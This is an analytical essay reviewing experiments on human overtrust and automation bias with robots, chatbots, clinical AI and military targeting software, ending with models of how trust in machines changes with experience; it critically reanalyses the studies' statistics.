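Participants had some reason for that belief, because the robot had claimed some skill, turned toward the pictures and agreed with their answer in a practice trial. The 12 trials then gave them very little evidence that it was faulty, although Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people might have inferred this from the frequent disagreement. If a student was right 72% of the time, a robot that was right 80% of the time would agree with them on between seven and eight of the 12 trials. The actual robot, which answered at random, agreed on six. Six agreements are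 only about one and a half times as likely from a robot that guesses as from one that is 80% accurate. A student who started out fairly sure that the robot was good would have had no reason to change their mind.

Participants overtrusted the robot in the sense defined earlier, because their trust exceeded its performance. But they weren't necessarily careless or biased, and a real crew would normally know more about its equipment. They can still be criticized for relying on an unproven machine in what they were supposed to treat as a matter of life and death, when the only grounds for trusting it were its own statement and those of the experimenters. A cautious person might have given it no weight until they had seen evidence that it was reliable, which this experiment never provided because nobody received feedback.

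A fair benchmark for overtrust would be the best result someone could have achieved with the information they had. To apply it, researchers have to give people a way to find out that the machine is poor, such as feedback or a picture they can inspect, and then see whether people use it. Researchers should also allow for people changing their minds by chance.

In the first experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), 123 students answered 30 two-option questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5, an OpenAI chatbot. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to argue for a particular answer, which was sometimes false. After each conversation, the student answered again and then learned the correct answer. For the fifth conversation, the researchers chose a question on which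 the student had been especially unsure, and the chatbot always argued against the student's first answer.

They assumed that a person with confidence *c* (from 0 to 1) would switch by chance with probability (1 − *c*)/2. Someone who is certain never switches, and someone with no idea switches half the time. This baseline averaged 40% on the last question, so if 40% of students had switched, the chatbot would have had no effect beyond chance. The same formula gives about 22% for the average confidence of Holbrook and colleagues' students, well below the 58% who reversed. Chance therefore can't explain much of their result, although the two confidence scales may not be quite comparable.

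A benchmark also has to count the good advice that people reject. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested different ways of presenting advice from an AI system that was right 75% of the time. With the richest version, participants followed 77.4% of the right advice, up from 67.8% with the plainest, but overrode only 35.4% of the wrong advice, down from 43.8%. They were more willing to follow the machine but no better at telling when they should. Because most of the advice was right, the share of appropriate responses still rose from about 62% to 67%. A researcher who looked only at the wrong advice would have concluded that the richest version did harm.

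### A robot in a smoke-filled corridor

The best-known experiment on following an unreliable robot involved a staged fire. Paul Robinette and colleagues at Georgia Tech describe it in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016). Each participant followed a robot labeled "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side to a meeting room. Wagner, one of the researchers, reports in the slide presentation *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations* that the robot guided 13 people efficiently and 13 by a roundabout route. On the roundabout route, it went into the wrong room and circled twice before finding the right one. A hidden researcher controlled the robot throughout.

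Each participant closed the door, completed a survey and read a magazine article while the researchers filled the corridor with artificial smoke, which set off the alarm. When the participant opened the door, the robot was brightly lit and pointing toward an unmarked exit at the back of the building. All 26 participants followed the robot, although the way they had come in was marked with exit signs.

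The researchers then tested 16 more participants, giving them stronger reasons not to follow the robot. For some, the robot broke down on the way to the meeting room, and an experimenter told them it had broken. For six others, it pointed to a dark room blocked by furniture. Robinette gave the combined results in BTPM NPR's *Would You Trust A Robot To Rescue You From A Burning Building?* (2016). Of the 42 people, 37 followed the robot, two stood beside it and three went to the front door and asked the experimenter what was going on. All of the first 26 had followed, so the five who didn't must have been among the last 16, which means 11 of those 16 still followed. Georgia Tech's press release *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* gives the total as 42 but quotes Robinette as saying that "all of the volunteers" followed, which is true only of the first 26.

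The first 26 people may not have made a mistake. The back exit might well have been the better one in a fire, and the robot's label suggested that it could identify the better exit. The only evidence against the robot was one clumsy trip to a meeting room, which was a reason to doubt its directions to an exit, but not a strong one. Only the six people whom the robot sent into a dark, blocked room got plainly bad advice, and that group is too small to show how common their response would be.

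According to Georgia Tech's release, the researchers' guess is that participants followed the robot because it became an authority figure under the time pressure of an emergency. In earlier computer simulations of the same situation, people had not trusted a robot that made mistakes. *The Development of Overtrust* suggests that real danger may increase trust, or that people in danger may be glad to pass responsibility to someone else. But participants gave the emergency low scores for realism, according to Wagner's slides, so they probably didn't feel in much danger. They reported being more confused, and most missed the exit sign because they were looking at the robot. Confused people who haven't seen another way out might follow anything that gives them a direction.

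The participants also knew they were in a study, and its organisers had told them a few minutes earlier to follow this robot. Many may have assumed that following it was still part of their task. A comparison group with a human guide, or just an illuminated arrow, would have shown how much the robot itself influenced them.

A later experiment with 112 people supports the basic observation. In *Characterizing evacuee behavior during a robot guided evacuation* (2023), researchers set off a smoke alarm without warning, and a robot offered to lead people to a distant, less familiar exit. About 95% followed. So people do follow robots in staged evacuations, but following a robot that has given no cause for doubt isn't overtrust. Wagner (2021), in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, warns that researchers can't assume people will react in a real emergency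 as they do in the laboratory. That seems right, and the low realism scores are a good reason to apply the warning to this experiment.

### Why people stop checking

Holbrook and colleagues' participants could not check the robot because the symbols had gone. Automation bias is more worrying when people can see the evidence and still follow the machine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes such a case from a study by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each one a standard category for how suspicious it looked. They also saw a suggested category that they thought came from a new AI product, though the researchers had made it up. The suggested category was right for the first 10 mammograms, to build confidence, and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

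When the suggestion was right, the least experienced readers gave the correct category 79.7% of the time. When it was wrong, they did so 19.8% of the time. For the most experienced readers the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Experience evidently helps a great deal, but even the best readers got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. (The comparison is with cases where the suggestion was right, so part of the gap may come from good suggestions helping, and not from bad ones misleading.)

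People check a machine's output less when checking takes more effort. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, reports that users defer more to an AI system when its output is harder to confirm independently, and that trainees and non-specialists agree more often with wrong output. Both findings fit the mammogram results, since a novice needs longer than an expert to judge whether a suggestion is right.

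A machine's good record gives people another reason to stop checking it. In Jones and colleagues' first experiment, a chatbot was right in all four of its earlier conversations with some students, and in only two of the four with others. When it then argued for a false answer to the last question, it persuaded 96% of the first group and 71% of the second. The groups were small (24 and 21 people), but the difference was in the expected direction.

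People may therefore miss a larger share of a good machine's errors than of a bad one's, even though the good machine is safer. Suppose one detector makes 20 errors in 100 cases and a wary operator catches 16 of them. A better detector makes two errors, and an operator who has stopped looking catches neither. The share of errors missed rises from 20% to 100%, although the number missed falls from four to two. The operator's inattention does most harm if conditions change. If the team moves from open ground into rubble, for example, and the better detector starts to make 20 errors as well, all 20 would get through.

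Workload probably makes this worse, because an operator who is also handling a radio and a map has less attention left for checking the machine. The experiments described here provide little direct evidence of this effect, though. Holbrook and colleagues' participants had only one task.

Time pressure probably contributes too, but people also follow wrong advice without it. Participants in the drone task could take as long as they liked over each decision. Jones and colleagues allowed students five minutes per conversation, and the students used an average of 1.2 minutes. Unlike soldiers under fire, these people had time to check the advice, so giving operators more time may not be enough to make them check.

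### Wrong advice from chatbots

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 find much the same pattern with chatbots. Most of them used models weaker than today's best, but this matters little for how people respond to errors, because the researchers generally planted the errors or chose questions the model would get wrong.

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked 3,132 people in five experiments about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. Participants could always decline to answer. The chatbot they could consult was wrong almost every time. In the first experiment, people without it declined 36% of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 6%. In the third, people with the chatbot answered fewer questions correctly (10%, against 28% without it) but were more confident (an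 average of about 76 out of 100, against 30).

Participants in that experiment did somewhat better when they earned ten cents for a right answer and lost ten cents for a wrong one. They asked for advice a little less often, and those with the chatbot got 17% right instead of 10%. People without the chatbot got 33% right. In the last experiment, the advice appeared automatically, and people still almost stopped saying "I don't know".

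People's reluctance to decline could have been sensible delegation to a tool they thought was reliable, because they had no way of knowing how bad its advice was. Marcoccia and colleagues rule this out because the advice was usually wrong. But they also found that better chatbots often answered most of these questions correctly, so someone used to those chatbots could reasonably have expected good answers here. The rise in confidence is more troubling, because people who can't check an answer should remember that it is unchecked.

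In other experiments by Jones and colleagues, participants who got feedback after each conversation sided 67% of the time with a chatbot that had been consistently right and 21% of the time with one that had been consistently wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and the researchers found no reliable difference. Participants evidently learned which chatbot to trust from the feedback, not from the quality of the arguments.

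Even feedback did not always stop people from following a wrong machine when they were very unsure. In the first experiment, a chatbot that had been wrong four times out of four still persuaded 61% of students on the last question, against a chance level of about 40%. Those students rated it as often wrong and said they would be unlikely to follow its advice in a real situation. Many of them relied on it despite their low trust, perhaps because a confident argument in front of them felt more relevant than the chatbot's record.

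Jones and colleagues also replaced the chatbot with another person. Participants accepted the chatbot's answer 83% of the time and the person's 65% of the time. The chatbot may have argued better, or people may have a special faith in machines. A short written hint persuaded people much less than a conversation did, which favours the first explanation. Target-recommendation software that can talk an operator through its reasoning may therefore be harder to resist than software that only displays a box on a screen.

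Physicians also follow wrong advice, though apparently less often. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training in using AI critically. Each diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

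Doctors with clean recommendations named the right diagnosis as their first choice in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for doctors with the flawed set. If the second group did equally well on its three clean cases, it was right in about 62% of the flawed ones. So these doctors seem to have usually rejected or ignored the planted error. Unlike Holbrook and colleagues' participants, they had relevant knowledge, other references to consult and about 12 minutes per case. Even so, wrong advice may have led them to miss the diagnosis in more than a quarter of the flawed cases.

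The trial had no group that worked without AI, so it can't show whether the flawed advice was worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which correct advice greatly improved their decisions, while wrong advice pushed their accuracy below its baseline.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports some reassuring evidence from a trial in a real clinic, where a chatbot helped prepare patients' consultations with specialists. An algorithm did little better than chance at telling the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who didn't. If doctors had been copying the chatbot's assessments wholesale, the notes should have looked different. But a good chatbot would often reach the same conclusions as the doctors, and then their notes would look alike whether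 or not they checked its work. The researchers planted no errors, so the trial doesn't show how many the doctors would have caught.

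## Do military personnel rely on machines too much or too little?

Most of the people in those experiments were civilians, who had little practice at the task and often no way to check the advice. Military personnel seem harder to mislead, at least in surveys. American cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as similar civilians, and Israeli personnel approved fewer strikes when software recommended them than when a human intelligence officer did. But people can avoid following bad advice by rejecting all advice, and some Israeli officers have described deferring to software in a real war. There isn't enough evidence to say whether soldiers generally rely on machines too much or too little.

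### Friend or enemy?

The aircraft task that the West Point cadets performed comes from a 2022 survey of the public. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave it to 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan.

Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. They practised on five aircraft with no time limit and found out after each one whether they were right. They then did ten more rounds with a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds. In the five easier rounds, the view was partly blocked, but a careful person could still identify the aircraft. In the five harder rounds, one of the three features was completely hidden.

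After most answers, participants received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The survey described some advisers as extensively tested and trained for these conditions, and others as still in testing. These descriptions were uninformative because every kind of adviser was equally likely to be right or wrong, but participants had no way of knowing this.

Horowitz and Kahn's participants switched answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. This rate isn't directly comparable with the 58% to 67% in the simulated drone strike, which counts only the cases where the robot disagreed. Advice that is right half the time contradicts about half of all first answers, however good those answers are, and people rarely switch when an adviser agrees with them. Horowitz and Kahn's participants therefore probably switched in about 46% of disagreements, which is much closer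 to the drone result.

Horowitz and Kahn's main finding is that people with a moderate background in AI were the most likely to change their answer on an algorithm's advice. Background was measured by an index of what people knew about AI, how much they had heard about it and how much they had used it. The estimated chance of changing an answer was 20% for people with the least background, 25% in the middle of the scale and 16% at the top. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. In their interpretation, complete beginners are wary of AI, people with a little knowledge follow it too readily, and those who know most rely on it about the right amount.

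The curve doesn't quite show this, because it counts everyone who switched, whether the advice they took was good or bad. It also includes the harder rounds, in which nobody could be sure of the answer. People at the 25% peak may therefore have used the algorithm at least as well as people at 16%. There are also few people at the top of the scale, since only 25 of the roughly 9,000 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly. The statistical model allows the curve only one smooth bend, so the estimate for the most knowledgeable people depends partly on data from everyone else.

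Horowitz and Kahn also found better evidence that knowledge helps, among people who had done poorly during practice. When these people switched between a wrong answer and a right one, the switch was an improvement around 50% of the time for those with little background in AI, rising to nearly 70% for those with a lot.

Skill at the task mattered too. Participants who got every practice aircraft wrong changed their answers on an algorithm's advice more than 25% of the time, while those with a perfect score did so 18% of the time. The one exception was when the adviser was a well-tested human analyst, and skilled and unskilled participants changed their answers about equally often, at around 24%. Participants with reason to be confident in their own skill gave less weight to the algorithm than to the analyst, although the two were equally accurate.

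Horowitz and Kahn thought members of the public were suitable for this experiment because they saw no reason why the people who identify aircraft in a real conflict would perform differently. Their later work with Resnick Samotin casts doubt on that assumption.

### The cadets at West Point

In May 2025 the director of a compulsory international relations course at West Point e-mailed 529 cadets about the survey. Kahn and colleagues report that 236 completed it, for bonus points worth 0.1% of the course total. They compared these cadets with 702 participants from the 2022 survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. For the main comparison, they used only the easier rounds in which the adviser was an algorithm.

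| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds counted | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on the algorithm's advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Counted as rejecting right advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Estimated chance of following advice that was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The percentages in the second row understate how often participants followed wrong advice. The totals of 516 and 1,592 are about what the design would produce if they included every easier round with an algorithm's advice, right or wrong. The advice was right in about half of those rounds, so participants could not have made the error in them. Leaving those rounds out roughly doubles the rates, to about 8% for cadets and 18% for civilians.

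The bottom row excludes them. Its figures come from a statistical model that also adjusts for background in AI, attitudes to AI, practice score, age and sex. The adjustment evidently changed little, since simple doubling gives almost the same result. The estimates are quite uncertain, with 95% confidence intervals of 4.4% to 12.1% for cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for civilians. The cadets made only 20 such errors in total.

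Even the adjusted rates understate how often wrong advice changed a right answer, because they include people who had already chosen the wrong answer and so couldn't be misled. If cadets and civilians were as accurate in these rounds as in practice (77% and 52%), wrong advice changed about 11% of the cadets' right answers and about 35% of the civilians'.

The counts in the third row don't seem to measure algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues conclude that cadets and civilians were equally prone to it, and that whatever protected cadets from bad advice didn't make them more open to good advice. But if half of the cadets' 516 rounds came with right advice, they "rejected" it in 229 of about 258 rounds, or nearly nine in ten. A cadet can reject right advice only after giving a wrong answer, and people who are right 77% of the time would give only about 59 wrong answers in 258 rounds. Most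 of the 229 must therefore be rounds in which cadets were already right and kept their answer. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the algorithm from confidence in one's own answer, but it apparently also counts agreement as rejection.

After a rough correction based on the same assumptions, cadets switched to the right answer in about 29 of the 59 rounds where they needed to, or half. Civilians did so in about 78 of 382, or a fifth. The civilian figure is doubtful because it would mean that they followed wrong advice more readily than right advice. The civilians were probably more accurate in these rounds than in practice. If they were right 65% of the time, they followed about 28% of both kinds of advice, as if they couldn't tell the difference. Either way, the cadets seem to have been better at telling good advice from bad, by a wider margin than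 the published comparison suggests.

It is less clear whether this advantage has anything to do with being a cadet. Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's teaching on AI and high-stakes decisions may explain it, but accept that they can't prove this. The two groups also differed in several other ways.

The military and civilian groups took the survey three years apart, and ChatGPT was released in between. Kahn and colleagues argue that the gap doesn't matter, because recognising an aircraft doesn't depend on knowledge of technology and the average person still knows little about AI. The first point is right, but the experiment measures how people respond to advice from something labelled AI, and by 2025 many people had seen a chatbot make a mistake. Repeating the survey with civilians would settle the matter cheaply.

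The civilians also came from nine countries, while the cadets were at an American academy. Men made up 72% of the cadets and 43% of the civilians. Fewer than half of the cadets who received the e-mail took part, and those who did may have been more interested in the subject or wanted the bonus points more.

The most obvious difference is that the cadets were much better at identifying aircraft. Skill could still be the explanation even though the statistical model adjusts for practice score and finds that it had no clear effect. Practice score is a crude measure of skill because it is based on five aircraft. Skilled people are also harder to persuade to change a right answer, but they have more right answers to change. These two effects could cancel out, hiding the influence of skill.

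The typical cadet was good at the task and also doubted that AI was generally better than people, and so had little reason to switch. Among civilians, the share who agreed that AI is on balance more accurate than people was 27 percentage points higher than the share who disagreed. Among cadets, the share who disagreed was 7 points higher than the share who agreed.

Cadets did pay attention to how the survey described the adviser. They switched almost twice as often when it was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still in testing (8.5% against 4.6%), while civilians of the same age hardly distinguished between the two. (The paper's summary tables give overall switching rates about twice as high as those in its text, so the ratio is more trustworthy than the percentages.) Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of calibrated trust, and outside a laboratory it would be,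 since tested equipment is usually better. But in the experiment the description had no bearing on the adviser's accuracy. Soldiers who rely on an official description will trust a machine the right amount only if the description is accurate.

### A replica of a targeting system

Cadets are officers in training, and most have never had to make a decision like approving a strike. For *Black Box Warfare*, published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July 2026, Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel. They rebuilt the interface and functions of a real decision-support system for military targeting and ran two experiments with the replica. Participants read intelligence about a possible target, from either the software or human intelligence officers, and decided whether to approve a strike.

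*The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, by Shereshevsky, Gross and Shandler, describes a planned study and leaves open whether people would defer to AI because it seems objective and efficient, or prefer human assessments because of AI's limits and doubts about who is accountable.

The results suggested that military personnel rely on machines too little. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, writes that participants were more willing to approve a strike on information from human officers than from AI, especially when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage (harm to civilians and their property), and that more detailed information eliminated this gap. The study's abstract, which Schneier (2026) reprints in *AI for Military Support*, is a little more cautious, stating that "explainable AI"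 features reduced the aversion and encouraged more thoughtful evaluation.

Shereshevsky says the result challenges legal scholars, many of whom assume that people will approve whatever the software proposes. He is right that they often make this claim without evidence, and his study is one of the few to test it on serving personnel. But the team's finding of "no evidence of automation bias" rests on a comparison between how participants responded to software and to people. Suppose that participants approved 90% of the strikes that human officers recommended and 80% of those that software recommended. This would count as algorithm aversion, even though they approved most of the software's recommendations, perhaps with little thought. The comparison therefore cannot identify officers who defer to all advice, whether it comes from a human or a machine.

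It is also hard to say whether approving fewer strikes shows better judgement, because that depends on which strikes people turn down. A human check is supposed to reject the software's mistakes. But if people reject sound recommendations that they would have accepted from a colleague, they are letting the source outweigh the evidence, and they may approve a more dangerous human recommendation instead. To tell these cases apart, researchers need to know which recommendations are right, as they did with the aircraft, and not just how often people approve recommendations from each source.

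Preferring the human source may have been reasonable even when both sources gave the same information. Participants might have assumed that an intelligence officer had noticed things that weren't in the report, or would have held back a doubtful case. They had little basis for judging whether the human source was better.

The larger gap at high collateral damage doesn't have to mean that people trust software less as the stakes rise. Suppose an officer thinks that a human report identifies a real target 90% of the time and a software report 80% of the time. Suppose also, crudely, that destroying a real target is worth 100 units and that the expected harm to civilians is *C* units whether or not the target is real. The officer should approve the strike only if the chance that the target is real, multiplied by 100, is greater than *C*. Either report is enough to justify the strike when *C*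 is 50, but only the human report is enough when *C* is 85. The officer's trust in each source is the same in both cases, but the strike requires stronger evidence when the expected harm is higher, so a small difference in trust can change the decision.

The same reasoning suggests why detail would close the gap. Without it, an officer has to judge a conclusion by its source instead of by the evidence. Detail would be an improvement if it helped people accept sound proposals and reject bad ones. If it only made the software more persuasive, people would accept more bad proposals as well as more sound ones.

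### Reports from a real war

Some accounts from Gaza suggest the opposite of what the experiment found. Serhan (2024), in *Israel's Use of AI in Gaza May Be Setting a New Warfare Norm*, says Israeli officers reported sometimes deferring to programs that suggest bombing targets. These officers had real experience with the systems, which a survey can't reproduce. But "sometimes" could mean one case in three or one in a hundred, and deferring to a program is a mistake only if the officer had reason to doubt it.

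Press reports had also claimed that people took only seconds to approve names generated by Lavender, an Israeli program that searches data for suspected combatants. Kahn and colleagues consider this probably incorrect. Citing later reporting, they say that the use of Lavender reflected how much certainty commanders had decided to require before a strike. If so, an officer who approved a weak recommendation may have been following the rules of engagement rather than trusting the program too much. Changing how individual officers think about AI would then do little to correct the threshold their commanders had set.

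The experiment and the press accounts can both be accurate. Survey participants considered a handful of proposals with no commander waiting, while an officer in a long campaign may see hundreds. Some participants may also have been more careful than they would be at work, because they knew researchers were studying their decisions and Israel's targeting software had drawn public criticism for years.

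Even if officers are just as cautious about algorithms at work, they could approve more strikes with an AI system because it can propose far more targets. Shereshevsky imagines a human-led process that finds a hundred legitimate targets a year and an AI system that generates fifty a day, or 18,250 a year. If officers approved 90% of the human proposals and only 30% of the AI system's, they would approve 90 strikes in the first case and 5,475 in the second. He argues that armies have often held back from lawful strikes partly because they couldn't find or attack every target. He worries that software removes this limit.

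### Trust on paper and support from the air

Other research measures what military personnel think of AI without having them use it. Paul Lushenko's *AI, Trust, and the War Room* (2025) reports a conjoint experiment in the US military. In this kind of experiment, people read descriptions of imaginary systems whose features, such as the amount of human supervision, vary at random. The researcher can then estimate how much each feature raises or lowers people's trust, even when those features usually come together in real systems.

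Kahn and colleagues say this study and an earlier one of cadets' attitudes, by Lushenko and Robert Sparrow, show that some military groups trust AI in theory but have a "conservative understanding of the appropriate use and oversight of AI". The West Point cadets fit that description, since they were more likely than civilians to find AI exciting and to see many beneficial uses for it, but also more likely to call it dangerous. These are attitudes, however, and an officer who wants close supervision of AI in principle may still accept its tenth recommendation of the night without checking it.

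Julia Macdonald and Jacquelyn Schneider surveyed American personnel who direct air strikes from the ground for *Battlefield Responses to New Technologies* (2019). These controllers generally preferred crewed aircraft to drones, particularly when friendly troops were in danger. Their own lives can depend on the choice of aircraft, so they have a strong reason to take it seriously.

Human pilots flew these drones remotely, so the controllers were choosing between two human crews. Their preference therefore does not show that they distrust autonomous machines. They may have thought that a pilot overhead could see more or would feel more responsible for the soldiers below. Some of these beliefs could be wrong, but a controller who holds them might still be willing to accept a target from an algorithm.

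Relying on a machine can affect the ethics of soldiers' decisions as well as their accuracy. The Australian Army Research Centre describes experiments on simulated battlefields that test whether vision AI, which identifies people and objects in images, reduces error and improves ethical decisions. Military writers often take such benefits for granted. In an account of similar work, the Centre quotes one who says that AI already lets militaries make "more accurate decisions".

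Testing ethical choice separately from identification is a good idea, because a soldier using a machine could identify more people correctly and still make worse decisions about whom to shoot. For example, a system might correctly label a man as an enemy fighter when he is standing next to a school or trying to surrender. If he is surrendering, the label could draw the soldier's attention away from his raised hands. Neither the aircraft task nor a count of approved strikes would reveal this problem.

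### Why soldiers and civilians might differ

These results differ from the heavy deference in the drone task partly because of how deference was measured. The cadets switched in 14% of all rounds with advice, according to the paper's summary table, which implies that they switched in about 28% of disagreements. The public switched in about 46% of disagreements in the same task, and civilians in the drone task switched somewhat more often than that. The results therefore seem to differ in degree rather than contradict each other. The Israeli study can't be compared on the same scale, because it compares software with human advisers and not with the right answer.

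Differences in the information people had probably explain much of the gradient. In the drone task they had only their memory of a symbol. In the easier aircraft rounds they could compare wings and tails with a guide, so a careful person had grounds for an answer before the advice arrived. The cadets were also good at making that comparison. Given the drone task, where skill at recognising aircraft is useless, cadets might well defer almost as much as the students did. Nobody seems to have tried this, though it would be the simplest way to find out whether military people are more resistant to the advice or just had an easier task.

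Feedback could matter as much. Participants in the aircraft task learned from practice rounds how good they were at it, while those in the drone task got no such feedback. Neither group was told how good the machine was. Soldiers who work with equipment every day do learn how good it is, at least when it fails in front of them. Bomb-disposal technicians, for example, distrusted robots that had spun in circles or lost their signal. Targeting software rarely fails so visibly. A team may study the results of a strike it approved, but it will often never learn whether a target it rejected was real. Rejecting good advice therefore goes unnoticed more easily than accepting bad advice, and a crew could become steadily more averse to a good system without seeing any sign of its own mistakes.

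Higher stakes don't affect everyone's reliance on machines in the same way. An officer worried about civilians has a reason to demand more evidence from software, as the Israeli participants apparently did. A soldier who thinks an aircraft is about to attack may see waiting as the greater risk and accept whatever identification is available. But nobody died in any of these experiments, and mistakes had almost no consequences for participants, so the results provide little evidence of how fear would change reliance on machines.

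In the aircraft task, Horowitz and Kahn estimate that people were only about 3.5 percentage points more likely to change their answer on an algorithm's advice in the harder rounds. Difficulty depended on both the time limit and how much of the aircraft was hidden, so the estimate doesn't isolate the effect of time pressure. Seven seconds may also be enough to compare a wing with a drawing, whereas checking a strike means finding out who is in a building and whether the information is still current.

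In a real campaign there may be no time for that. The first day's 1,000 or so strikes on Iran averaged about one every 86 seconds. Many teams work at once and planners choose some targets long in advance, so this average doesn't show how long anyone had to approve a strike. But critics at a hearing in Washington in September 2026 warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate its output, as Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. Where that happens, even a skilled and sceptical officer, much like the students in the drone task, has a recommendation on the screen and no practical way to check it.

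## How does trust form, break and spread within a small team?

An operator who cannot check a recommendation can still consider how well the machine has performed before. Most of the experiments described so far tested people who had worked with a machine for an hour or less. Soldiers who keep the same equipment for weeks see it succeed and fail many times and hear about it from teammates. Researchers can predict fairly well how one person's trust changes with this kind of experience, at least in a simulator. They know less about how trust spreads through a crew. Adding a second person to catch the machine's mistakes seems to help much less than one would expect.

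### A running count of successes and failures

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, treat trust as a number between 0 and 1 that a person revises after every task. Their model has two running totals, *a* for evidence in the machine's favour and *b* for evidence against it, and trust is *a*/(*a* + *b*). Each success adds a fixed amount to *a*, and each failure adds a fixed amount to *b*. The two amounts can differ, because earlier experiments had found that a failure usually changes trust more than a success does. (Strictly, *a* and *b* define a Beta distribution, a curve showing how plausible each level of trust is, and the formula gives its average.)

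Suppose a soldier receives a new mine-detecting robot and starts with *a* = 6 and *b* = 4. For this soldier, a success adds 1 and a failure adds 3.

| What has happened | *a* | *b* | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 6 | 4 | 0.60 |
| Five successes | 11 | 4 | 0.73 |
| Then one failure | 11 | 7 | 0.61 |
| Then five more successes | 16 | 7 | 0.70 |

One failure removes nearly all the trust that five successes had built, and it takes about eight more successes to bring trust back to 0.73.

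The starting totals represent what the soldier believes before working with the robot. Webb and Hunt (2026), in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, discuss "swift trust", the provisional trust that people need when a team forms quickly. Swift trust in a robot can come from, for example, a certificate or earlier dealings with its supplier. Ukrainian crews whose robots last only a few missions must rely heavily on this kind of trust.

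The size of the totals matters as well as their ratio. A soldier who starts with 60 and 40 also has trust of 0.60, but five successes raise it only to 0.62. Totals grow with experience, so a veteran's trust is hard to change. If the soldier in the table sees 90 successes and 10 failures, trust is about 0.74, and another failure lowers it by less than two points, compared with twelve for the early failure.

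This stability makes sense as long as the robot's performance stays the same. Suppose the team moves to ground where the robot is right only half the time. After five successes and five failures there, the veteran's trust is still 0.67. A newcomer who started at 0.60 and saw the same ten tasks would be down to 0.37. If these numbers stand for how often each soldier expects the robot to be right, the veteran trusts it too much and the newcomer too little. Guo and Yang acknowledge that their model assumes the machine's ability stays constant.

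The newcomer trusts the machine too little because failures count more than successes. If a machine succeeds with probability *r*, and successes and failures have weights *s* and *f*, trust eventually settles at *rs*/(*rs* + (1 − *r*)*f*), which matches the machine's reliability only if the two weights are equal. With a weight of 1 for successes and 3 for failures, a robot that is right 90% of the time ends up with trust of 0.75.

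The harm a missed mine can do should change how the soldier acts on the robot's output, as with the sensitive detector in rubble. It doesn't justify giving failures more weight when estimating how often the robot is right.

### People who fit the model and people who don't

Guo and Yang tested the model on data from 39 people who had steered four simulated drones with a joystick while looking for threats in the drones' pictures. They had help from an automatic detector that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. Each person completed 100 trials and rated their trust after every one. To predict one person's ratings, the researchers used data from the other 38 and that person's own ratings from the first ten trials and every tenth trial afterwards.

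Guo and Yang's model predicted people's trust with a typical error of 0.072, or about 7 points on a 100-point scale. Two older models had errors of 0.101 and 0.139, but Guo and Yang had removed the parts of those models that use a person's behaviour, so that all three worked from the same information. The error of Guo and Yang's model fell to 0.059 when people reported their trust every second trial and rose to 0.085 when they reported it every 25th.

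These are good results, but the task may have been fairly easy. Most participants' trust changed in the early trials and then levelled off, so a rule that repeated each person's last rating might also have done well. Comparing the model with that rule would show how much counting successes and failures adds.

The average also hides people whom the model fits badly. Guo and Yang sorted participants into three groups according to how large the prediction error was and how low their trust was. They call people who roughly followed the model "Bayesian decision makers". "Oscillators" had trust that swung up and down far more than the machine's record could explain. "Disbelievers", of whom there were four clear cases, reported very low trust almost throughout. (The first name is a little flattering, because someone who gives failures three times the weight of successes can fit the model well and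 still end up with the wrong level of trust.)

Other experiments in the same line of research have found the same three types. *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task* (Bhat and colleagues, 2022) found that disbelievers expected less of automation than the other two groups, and that oscillators were more frustrated than Bayesian decision makers. *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (Chung and Yang, 2024) found all three types among 130 people who worked with a less accurate detector, which was right between 62% and 70% of the time. Disbelievers were the least likely to follow the detector without looking at the pictures themselves.

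Chung and Yang's reliability levels differed only in the number of threats, which fell from 50 in 100 sites at the top level to 10 in 100 at the bottom. In every group, the detector caught 80% of real threats and raised a false alarm at 40% of harmless sites. In the bottom group, 36 of the 44 alarms were therefore false. A crew could see the same change with the same equipment if it moved to an area with fewer enemies. The detector would then seem to have got worse on a simple count of successes and failures.

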